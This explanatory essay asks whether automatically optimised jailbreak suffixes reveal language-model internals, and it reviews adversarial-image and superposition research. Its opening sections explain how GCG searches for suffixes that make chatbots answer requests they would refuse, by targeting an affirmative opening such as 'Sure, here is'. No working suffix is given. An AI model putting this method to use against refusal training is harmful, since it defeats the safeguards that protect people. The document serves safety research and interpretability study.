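# Do automatically discovered jailbreak strings reveal a model's internal representations?

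## What is an optimised jailbreak string, and what could it reveal?

An optimised jailbreak string is text, found by an automatic search, that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and a chatbot is a language model with further training in dialogue. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, but users have long got around that training with clever wording, a practice known as jailbreaking. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a search program could produce jailbreaks without a human author. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a suffix to the request. Most of these suffixes look meaningless to a human reader because they consist of word fragments, stray punctuation and names with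 no sentence around them.

Researchers disagree about what such a string's success reveals about the model. The string may expose something the model learned from its training data, or it may exploit an accident in how the model represents information internally. Or its success may mostly reflect the goal researchers set for the search.

### What happens to a request inside a chatbot

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard arithmetic, set out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), each layer adds two contributions to a running vector at every token position. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier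 positions, and the other from a small network that works on each position separately. The running vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) points out that attention is the only component that carries information from one token to another. Software wraps every request in a fixed chat template, which ends with a few markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These markers are the same whether the user wants a cake recipe or a bomb recipe, so if their activations differ between the two requests, attention must have brought the difference in from the earlier text. The model also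 computes the first word of its answer at the last marker. Much of the research on jailbreak suffixes therefore looks at activations there.

Refusal comes from a late stage of training. A model trained only to predict web text will continue almost any text. Developers then adjust its parameters, using example dialogues or human preferences between answers, until it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones.

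### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG needs a number to push down, which machine-learning researchers call a loss. Zou and colleagues chose the negative log-probability of an affirmative opening:

L(suffix) = −log p(opening | request, suffix)

The opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a model assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a short opening, the product is 0.1. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product, about 2.3. If a better suffix raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3. The request stays fixed while the suffix changes.

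The target is an opening such as "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request, on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. The restatement matters because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke could also produce "Sure". The loss has no term for refusal, harm or whether the suffix makes sense. The search therefore selects a suffix only for how probable it makes a few opening words, whatever the suffix does inside the model.

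Pushing the loss down is awkward because text is discrete. There is no halfway point between two tokens, while gradients, the slopes that guide most machine learning, describe very small steps. GCG gets around this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a single one. The model's arithmetic would accept other numbers in those places, so the slope of the loss exists for every entry. The estimated effect of replacing token *a* with token *b* is then

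ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂e_b − ∂L/∂e_a

where e_a and e_b are the entries for the two tokens. A real swap, however, goes the whole distance from one token to the other, and the loss can bend anywhere along the way. A swap with an excellent slope may make things worse. GCG therefore uses the slopes only to draw up a shortlist of promising swaps across all positions in the suffix. It samples from the shortlist, runs the model on each candidate to get the true loss, keeps the best and starts again.

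Nothing in this procedure favours readable text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten positions allow 10^50 strings, and only a tiny fraction of them are sensible sentences. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) offer a more specific reason in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. In two models whose training text they could search, optimised prompts relied more than natural prompts on tokens that were rare in that text. They suggest that rare tokens give the search a stronger signal because they have had less training, but this is a guess. Their prompts also imitated the effect of harmless prompts and did not break refusals, so the result applies to jailbreak suffixes only by analogy. Some suffixes are partly readable. Zou and colleagues found one containing a phrase in near-plain English that asked for an affirmative opening, which is roughly what the search was optimising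 for.

The technique is older than jailbreaking. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one gradient computation to estimate how every possible character swap would affect a text classifier. Changing the last letter of "mood" in a news story about Soweto moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added exact re-scoring of a shortlist and used the technique for a different purpose, to find out what a model had already learned. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" placed after film reviews, RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, sorted the reviews into positive and negative with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a sensible hand-written prompt. GCG's main change was to consider swaps at every position in each round, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot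 from 2023, that change raised the success rate at forcing exact harmful sentences from 25% to 88%.

So nearly the same search has served both as an attack and as a way to read out a model's knowledge. The film reviews had correct labels to check the reading against, but nothing comparable exists for a jailbreak suffix.

### Features, directions, probes and interventions

"Feature" is the most important term for describing what a suffix affects inside a model, but its meaning is unsettled. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion "central yet elusive". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary of activation patterns, and a component of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) clears up some of the confusion with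 a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and a content, the thing it represents. The content sense is more useful for jailbreak strings. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents and uses, such as a sentence being in French.

One candidate vehicle is a direction, a line in the space of activations along which a feature is thought to vary. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) constructs directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, including honesty and deception. It has a language model write matched stories for each side of a pair, averages a second model's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. In a toy model with two-number activations, honest stories might average (3, 1) and deceptive ones (1, 1). The difference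 is (2, 0), so only the first number tracks honesty. The same subtraction, applied to harmful and harmless requests, gives the refusal direction. Real directions are harder to separate, partly because models may store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), which makes the directions overlap. *From Stories to Features* warns that a high reading along one direction may come from a neighbouring one.

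A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of an English–French translation model. The probe receives the first layer's activations, labelled by whether the input was English or French, and adjusts until its error levels off. Low error shows that the activations carry information about the language, but not that the model uses that information or that the probe has learned the intended property. In one experiment Yetman describes, probes for true and false statements worked well at first, but some did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements.

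In a causal intervention, researchers change a value inside a model and observe how its behaviour changes. The standard example uses Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in the model's activations that encoded whose disc lay on each square, then edited the activations to change the encoded owner of one disc. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, although the input was the same list of moves.

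Probes and interventions can support different conclusions, as they have for optimised strings. Melamed and colleagues trained probes that distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only a handful of activation values. They then set the most informative values to zero, expecting this to disrupt the optimised prompts more. In most layers, it disrupted the natural prompts about as much. The probes had found a real difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not a mechanism that only the optimised ones depend on.

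### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"This string reveals a representation" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is a sensitivity claim, which holds that the model's output depends on the string. Researchers can establish this by running the request with the suffix, without it, and with random suffixes of the same length. A successful GCG suffix is almost guaranteed to pass this test, because the search selected it for its effect on the output. We can infer little from this behaviour about the process that produces it. Yetman illustrates this with a driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route, and who may have a map or may simply have taken every right turn.

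A mechanism claim is the further claim that the string acts through an internal variable that also works on ordinary text. Three findings would support it: the string shifts the variable, undoing the shift restores the refusal, and the variable's normal variation already determines which ordinary requests the model refuses. The second finding needs a control, because any large disturbance might break a fragile attack. Scherbakov and colleagues included one when they tested GCG attacks on Qwen3-8B. Pushing activations back along safety-related directions cut the average harmfulness score of the answers from 0.527 to 0.079. Matched random directions cut it to 0.377, about a third of the full effect, so that part of the drop isn't evidence about safety features specifically.

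A meaning claim is that the string conveys content to the model, perhaps the same content as a readable instruction. Yetman offers a usable standard, in which an internal state represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system can exploit the information, doing so supports robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. If a suffix means "answer as a fictional villain", it should produce internal states like those that the plain English sentence produces. It should also have the same side effects, such as a villainous answer to a question about gardening. If the suffix removes refusals but does nothing else that the sentence does, that translation is wrong, though another might be right.

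The last is a learned-structure claim, that the string exploits something that the model learned from data and that generalises. Evidence for it has to cover more than one model and more than one request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* that suffixes often work on prompts and models for which nobody optimised them. This suggests learned structure, but the models may be related. Zou and colleagues observed that Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which may be why suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked so well on ChatGPT's models. Better evidence would come from retraining a model on different data to see whether the weakness changes, or on the same data with different random starting values to see whether it remains. Even a learned pattern need not carry a message. It could be a non-robust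 feature, which predicts the right answer on ordinary data but reverses under a tiny change to the input.

An invented model shows how much the first claim can differ from the others. The model computes two numbers, *h* and *u*, and refuses whenever *h* − *u* is above zero. Training has made *h* a good measure of harm, with a value of 3 for a typical harmful request and −2 for a typical harmless one. The weights that compute *u* still have their random starting values, and *u* is 0 on all ordinary text. One token in the vocabulary never occurred in training. Its vector is also random and happens to raise *u* to 5. A search will find that token. Adding it to a typical harmful request lowers *h* − *u* from 3 to −2, so the model answers.

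The sensitivity claim holds. The mechanism claim fails because *u* plays no part in ordinary refusals, and *h*, which does, has not changed. The meaning claim fails because *u* carries information only about whether the odd token is present. The learned structure claim also fails, because the token would most likely do nothing if the model were retrained from different random starting values.

Several reasonable tests would still come out positive. A probe would perfectly separate prompts with the token from prompts without it. Resetting *u* to 0 would restore the refusal, and raising *u* by hand would make the model comply with harmful requests that do not contain the token. The token would even work on every request whose *h* is below 5, so it would look universal. Recording *u* over a large sample of ordinary requests would reveal the error, because *u* would never change.

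## Do adversarial images exploit flaws or learned features?

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Attackers find these patterns much as GCG finds suffixes, but pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly without testing token swaps.

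Most early explanations attributed such images to flaws in the classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the classifier was often right to learn the patterns because they help predict the correct answer on ordinary photographs. The debate that followed, which concerns the learned-structure claim, gave researchers the terms "bugs" and "non-robust features" that they now apply to jailbreak suffixes. The invented chatbot with one odd token had a bug in this sense, since the number *u* that the token raised predicted nothing about ordinary requests.

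### What makes a feature non-robust?

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" more loosely than most people who study language models. For them it is any function *f* that takes an image and returns a number, scaled so that its average over the whole collection is 0 and its variance is 1. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or something nobody has a word for. Suppose there are two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is ρ-useful if

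E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, where E is the average over images *x*. The product is positive whenever the feature points to the right animal. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it passes a harder test:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ is a set of permitted changes, such as all changes below a certain size. An adversary picks the worst change in Δ for each image. A useful feature is non-robust if the average under these worst-case changes is negative.

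Suppose a score for ear shape has a usefulness of 0.8, and the permitted changes to an image can lower it by at most 0.1. Its worst case is 0.7, so it is robust. A faint texture in the fur has a usefulness of 0.3, but the same changes can lower it by 0.5. Its worst case is −0.2, so an adversary can turn it into evidence for the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features.

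For a linear feature, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the worst case has a simple form. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived it:

worst case = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖ / s

Here ε is the size of the largest permitted change, ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector, and *s* is how much the weighted sum typically varies across real images. A feature is fragile if it varies little across real images compared with how strongly it responds to a deliberate change.

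Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because it allows any function to count as a feature. Every robust feature then has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real images but differs on images very close to them. Every collection of images therefore has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about a particular collection by finding them there. Goh showed that the definition also admits mixtures of unrelated parts. If we add the ear-shape score to a noise pattern that has nothing to do with animals, the sum is useful because of the ears and fragile because of the noise. It counts as a useful non-robust feature, although neither part is both useful and fragile. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted Goh's point about the definition but said that their experiments ruled out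 such mixtures.

For images, Δ usually limits how much the pixels may change. A jailbreak suffix adds visible tokens, so calling it a non-robust feature requires defining which changes to a text count as small. It also requires a counterpart to *y*, the correct label that the feature is supposed to predict.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, altered the pixels slightly until the classifier assigned the photograph to that class, and then labeled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like the original with scrambled labels. They trained a second classifier from scratch on this dataset alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct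 labels.

The second classifier passed the test. It should have failed if the alterations had exploited only flaws peculiar to the first classifier, because it would then have learned to look for patterns that play no part in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment with two ways of choosing the target and on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 and a selection from the larger ImageNet collection sorted into nine groups of animals. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet selection.

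| Training images for the second classifier | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible animal doesn't predict the picture's label. With fixed targets, each class moves to the next one in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". The visible animal then predicts the label perfectly during training, but a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the second classifier must have relied more on something in the alterations than on shape. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this by scoring it against the shifted labels, which it matched only 16.2% of the time.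 This version also addresses Goh's mixtures. An alteration would flip only the noise in such a mixture, so the second classifier would have learned from it to associate the ears with the wrong label.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a first classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which uses altered images with their correct labels to make a model depend less on fragile features. With fixed targets, the second classifier learned almost nothing useful from alterations made against the first, scoring 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

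In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made training images meant to keep only the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. They adjusted an unrelated photograph until the classifier's last-layer activations matched those for a chosen photograph, then gave the adjusted image the chosen photograph's label. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean photographs and 48.2% under a mild attack, compared with about 95% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original photographs. When they matched an ordinary classifier's activations instead, a model trained on the resulting images scored 87.7% on clean photographs and 0.8% under the attack. The training procedure was the same throughout, so the vulnerability must depend at least partly on the data.

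### Attacks that leave nothing to learn

Nakkiran agreed that standard attacks find features, but showed that an attacker who wants bugs can find those too. The method adds a term to the attacker's loss:

L(f, x′, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, true class)

Here x′ is the altered image, *f* is the classifier under attack, and each f_i is a sister model with the same architecture and training images as *f* but different random starting values. The loss is low when *f* gives the wrong answer and ten sister models give the right one.

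This attack fooled its own target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%). Nakkiran then tried the images on a newly trained model that had played no part in the search. The standard attack produced the intended wrong answer there 52.1% of the time, and the new attack 0.8%. With the fixed-target relabelling, a model that trained on standard adversarial images scored 23.7% on clean photographs, while one that trained on the non-transferring images scored 2.5% and agreed with the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. (The 23.7% is not comparable with the 43.7% above, because Nakkiran used a different limit on the alterations.)

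The added term rewards anything that makes the sister models more confident in the true class, so the attack may have strengthened features of the original animal as well as avoiding features of the target. With fixed targets, stronger cat features make it easier for a model to learn that cats are deer, which might account for part of the drop. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments with random targets, where extra evidence for the original animal cannot help to predict the label. Training on standard adversarial images gave 62.0% accuracy on clean photographs, while training on the non-transferring ones gave 11.3%, which is close to guessing, so the non-transferring alterations do seem to contain nothing that generalises.

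Nakkiran also built a classification problem in which bugs appear even though the images have no fragile pattern to learn. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight random noise in the pixels, and one label in ten is wrong. Brightness separates the classes so well that a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these "adversarial squares" until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. Nakkiran argues that the network can only fit the wrong labels by making its output change very steeply between nearly identical pictures. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

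Engstrom and colleagues did not dispute any of this. They had never meant that all adversarial images exploit features, and had said so in a footnote to the original paper. They had argued that classifiers would still be vulnerable if every bug were fixed, because useful but fragile features would remain. They also pointed out that the images that failed to transfer to other classifiers also failed to teach them, as their account would predict. In the original experiments, the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial images made for the first classifier.

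Both sides agree that bugs and features exist, so it matters how often attacks exploit each. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by training four sister models for each classifier and comparing the sisters' average output before and after an attack. If that output hardly moves, the attack has probably exploited a bug in one model. If it moves about as far as it would between real photographs of the two classes, the attack has altered a feature that the sisters also use. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could change by at most 3 out of 255 brightness levels, about 40% of successful standard attacks moved the sisters' output less than a tenth of the distance between real photographs. With a limit of 8 levels, only 0.2% did. Attacks evidently need smaller changes to exploit bugs, but when larger changes are allowed, they mostly alter shared features, even though their loss doesn't reward this.

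Changing the training method also affected bugs and features differently. When Crawford and colleagues used a method that discourages steep changes in the loss, the 40% fell to 16%. But the smallest change that would alter a shared feature stayed the same, at about a quarter of what an adversarially trained model could withstand. This difference would be hard to explain if there were only one weakness.

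Several other facts that people cite in this debate are consistent with both explanations. Adversarial images often transfer between models, which could be because the models have learned the same fragile features or because models with similar designs and the same training data make the same mistakes. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images (from about 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Ilyas and colleagues), perhaps because it removes useful features, or perhaps because any strong constraint on training does so. The fixed-target experiment is much better evidence because it should have failed if the alterations exploited only bugs.

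### Where did the second classifier's accuracy come from?

Two other contributors to the 2019 exchange asked whether the relabelling experiments really isolated non-robust features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations contained robust features. Pushing a photograph towards "plane" might, for example, make the whole picture slightly bluer. Blue sky is a robust feature, and in the random-target set, where nothing visible predicts the label, even a faint tint would help a classifier. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. After training on the random-target set, it scored 23.5% on clean photographs. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet selection, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Robust features could therefore account for at least a quarter of what the second classifier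 gained over guessing, and possibly more, since a non-linear classifier might extract more from them. On the fixed-target set, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the fixed-target result was better supported, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set with this concern in mind.

The objection in Wallace (2019), *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is more fundamental because it doesn't rely on altered images. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching about 63% accuracy, and had it label all 50,000 training photographs. Wallace then discarded the photographs it had labelled correctly, leaving 18,768 unaltered photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on correctly labelled test photographs. In another experiment, a network trained to read handwritten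 digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels read digits with 91% accuracy.

Wallace explains the relabelling experiment as distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another through its answers. The labels came from a trained model, so they carried information about that model even when they were wrong. On this reading, the second classifier partly reconstructed the first, and the alterations to the images were unnecessary.

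Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network that trains on this mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is useful for classifying real photographs. The feature that passes from one network to the other has to generalise, or the new network would do badly on the test.

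That seems right, but Wallace still has a point. Success on clean photographs shows that useful information reached the second classifier, but not whether it came through the alterations or the choice of labels. The first classifier gave nearly all of Nakkiran's images their assigned labels, so the labels matched its answers just as they did in Wallace's experiment, yet the new model did not come to resemble the first. Labels that match a trained model's answers are therefore not enough to make a new model resemble it, and the content of the alterations matters.

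### Do the patterns help under other kinds of training?

All these experiments trained classifiers on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything else. They rebuilt the two collections from the companion experiment, one with images matched to a robust classifier and the other to an ordinary one, and trained models on each with three methods that use no labels. One method teaches a model to give similar activations to differently altered copies of the same picture, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original photographs.

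When models were trained with labels, as in the original study, the two collections scored almost equally well, at 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues took each collection's worst result across all the training methods, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial images also transferred well between three architectures when all were trained with labels, but poorly to models trained in other ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, and aren't "real" features.

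That conclusion assumes that a real feature must be useful to every training method, which is a demanding standard. Training without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern in a picture that mostly shows something else, as the pictures in the non-robust collection do, so a low score might mean only that the pattern wasn't useful to these methods. Li and colleagues also extracted fragile patterns from one of the models trained without labels. Training on these patterns with the same label-free method gave 60.0% accuracy, while ordinary training with labels reached only 18.7%. Different kinds of training may therefore each have their own fragile features.

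The robust collection is less robust than it first appeared. Under a stronger battery of attacks, Li and colleagues found that models trained on it with labels kept only about 12% accuracy, and they argued that features in the data cannot fully explain adversarial images. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the shortfall but disagreed about the cause. In their version, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. But most of the successful attacks also affected the sister models, so those attacks were not bugs. They proposed that a network can build new fragile features from images constructed to contain only robust ones. If so, whether a feature is robust depends on both what the image contains and how a network processes it.

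Whether a non-robust feature is useful also depends on the images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. The second classifier beat guessing on all of them. On one set of tissue images it reached 59%, where guessing gives 11%. Some of that accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh measured, since Mouton and colleagues did not use fixed targets. They also compared ordinary classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which are discouraged from using non-robust features. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on ordinary test images, but on most of the sets it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points when the test images were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded. A pattern that helps a classifier on one hospital's images can therefore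 mislead it when the camera changes.

Some fragile patterns may mislead classifiers even on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet. In 4% to 5% of cases, the ordinary classifier was wrong and the adversarially trained one was right, although the latter was less accurate overall. Any two imperfect classifiers will disagree about some photographs, so some of these cases may not involve a misleading pattern. But removing fine detail corrected about 32% of the errors in one set of these cases, as we would expect if fine detail had caused them.

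Zhang and colleagues then transplanted the fine detail from the misread photographs onto other pictures. The transplanted detail produced the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases, whereas recombining a photograph with its own detail preserved the error 99.9% of the time. These patterns seem to work only in combination with the rest of the picture. This fits poorly with the idea that an image contains separate features that can be added or removed one by one, and it suggests that studying a pattern in isolation may reveal little about what a classifier computes from the whole picture.

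### Artefacts as a third possibility

Buckner thinks the choice between bugs and features leaves out a third category, the artefact. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues count against the view that classifiers are responding to random noise, but they don't show that the classifiers have found a real property of cats. In signal processing, an artefact is a pattern that the recording or processing method introduces, such as a lens flare in a photograph. The flare is useful for prediction because its position and brightness depend on where the light source is. But it was not in the scene, and its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light.

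Another of Buckner's examples comes from engineering. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up a finite number of smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal at that point. Buckner also used to cycle through a German forest where flickering sunlight set off a visual migraine, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of view. The blind spot appeared nowhere else during that stay, so it was a perfect sign of being in the forest, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

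If non-robust features are like this, they could pass every test in the relabelling experiments, because they would predict labels on new photographs and models with similar designs would share them. Crawford and colleagues' sister models all had the same architecture as the classifier under attack, so their measure would count an artefact of that architecture as a feature. The way networks store information might also produce such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to one form of storage, superposition.

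Buckner is cautious about calling non-robust features artefacts. That humans can't see a pattern is weak evidence that it is one. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to us, and those contrasts may decide whether a mating display succeeds. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose of the image. A lens flare is a defect in a survey photograph, but J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film. Adversarial images are particularly hard to judge because people make them only to get different responses from humans and machines, and there is usually no further fact about what they depict.

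Buckner suggests tracing particular patterns to particular design choices, as engineers did when they found that a setting in image generators was causing checkerboard marks. Another strategy is to study the same data with very different methods and trust a pattern more if it keeps appearing. The comparison by Li and colleagues is roughly this kind of test. Non-robust features did badly on it, but the methods differed in what they needed from an image as well as in the artefacts they might produce.

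Buckner's remaining suggestion is to intervene on the pattern. If changing it in the world also changes the thing it predicts, it is unlikely to be a mere artefact. A migraine aura would fail this test, because medication might stop the aura but would not change the forest. The test is stricter than the interventions that researchers perform on activations. Editing a number inside a model can show that the model uses it, but a model can use an artefact just as readily.

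## Can the way a model stores features predict which attacks work?

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, but the features' directions overlap, so changing one feature also alters the network's readings of others. An attacker can exploit these side effects. This explanation is easier to test than most in the debate over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features, because anyone who knows how a network has arranged its directions can calculate an attack in advance and compare it with the one a search finds.

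### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier has to choose among four classes but can store only two numbers about each input. It gives class 1 the direction (1, 0), class 2 (0, 1), class 3 (−1, 0) and class 4 (0, −1). To store an input, it multiplies each direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results. To score a class, it takes the dot product of the stored numbers and that class's direction.

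If the evidence is (1, 0.6, 0, 0), the classifier stores (1, 0.6). These are the scores for classes 1 and 2, so it correctly picks class 1. If the evidence changes to (0.85, 0.75, 0.15, 0), class 1 is still the right answer because it has the most evidence. But the evidence for class 3 cancels some of the evidence for class 1, so the classifier stores (0.70, 0.75) and picks class 2. With four dimensions and a perpendicular direction for each class, the scores for classes 1 and 2 would have been 0.85 and 0.75, and the classifier would have correctly picked class 1.

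The general formula for reading out feature *j* is

readout of j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

Here a_i is the activation of feature *i* and v_i is its direction, with length 1. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the other features. A dot product of 0 means two directions are perpendicular and do not interfere. For class 1 in the example, the formula gives 0.85 + 0.15 × (−1) = 0.70.

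This arrangement works well if evidence for classes 1 and 3 rarely appears in the same input, because then there is usually nothing to cancel. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, can therefore share space with little interference. Larger networks also have more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each overlap can then be tiny, but an attacker can add up many of them. If 400 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.05 raises the target's readout by 1.

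### Does more overlap make a network easier to attack?

The idea that superposition might explain adversarial examples comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were all common stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs, as in the example above. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

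Elhage and colleagues then calculated which change to an input would do the most damage, limiting the change to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can remain the best way to store sparse features however much data there is. This distinguishes the weakness from the one in Nakkiran's black and white squares, which came from fitting wrong labels. But Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

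In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested whether changing a network's superposition changes its vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers, varying how often the features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, which suggests that vulnerability depends on which features overlap as well as how much they overlap.

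"Features per dimension" is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, so doubling every weight quadruples it, even though in many classifiers this would leave every answer unchanged. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) criticise the measure for this reason in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. It is more defensible in the toy networks, which use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct. Doubling those weights would roughly quadruple the output and ruin the reconstruction, so the size of the weights matters there, but the measure can't be carried over to ordinary networks.

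A network that stores more features might also be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to work with, whether or not they overlap. To separate this effect from the effect of overlap, researchers need a task in which they can vary the number of features and the number of dimensions independently.

### Calculating the attack in advance

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their larger version of the four-class example, a network receives evidence for each class, compresses it into a few numbers and has to name the class with the most evidence. The researchers can recompute the right answer after any change to the input, so they can tell whether an attack fooled the network or changed the right answer.

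Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class *j* to class *k*. Stevinson and colleagues proved that, among changes of a given length, the one that most increases class *k*'s score relative to class *j*'s is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j)

W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. To prove the result, note that a change δ moves the gap between the scores by the dot product of δ and the vector on the right. For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ is parallel to that vector.

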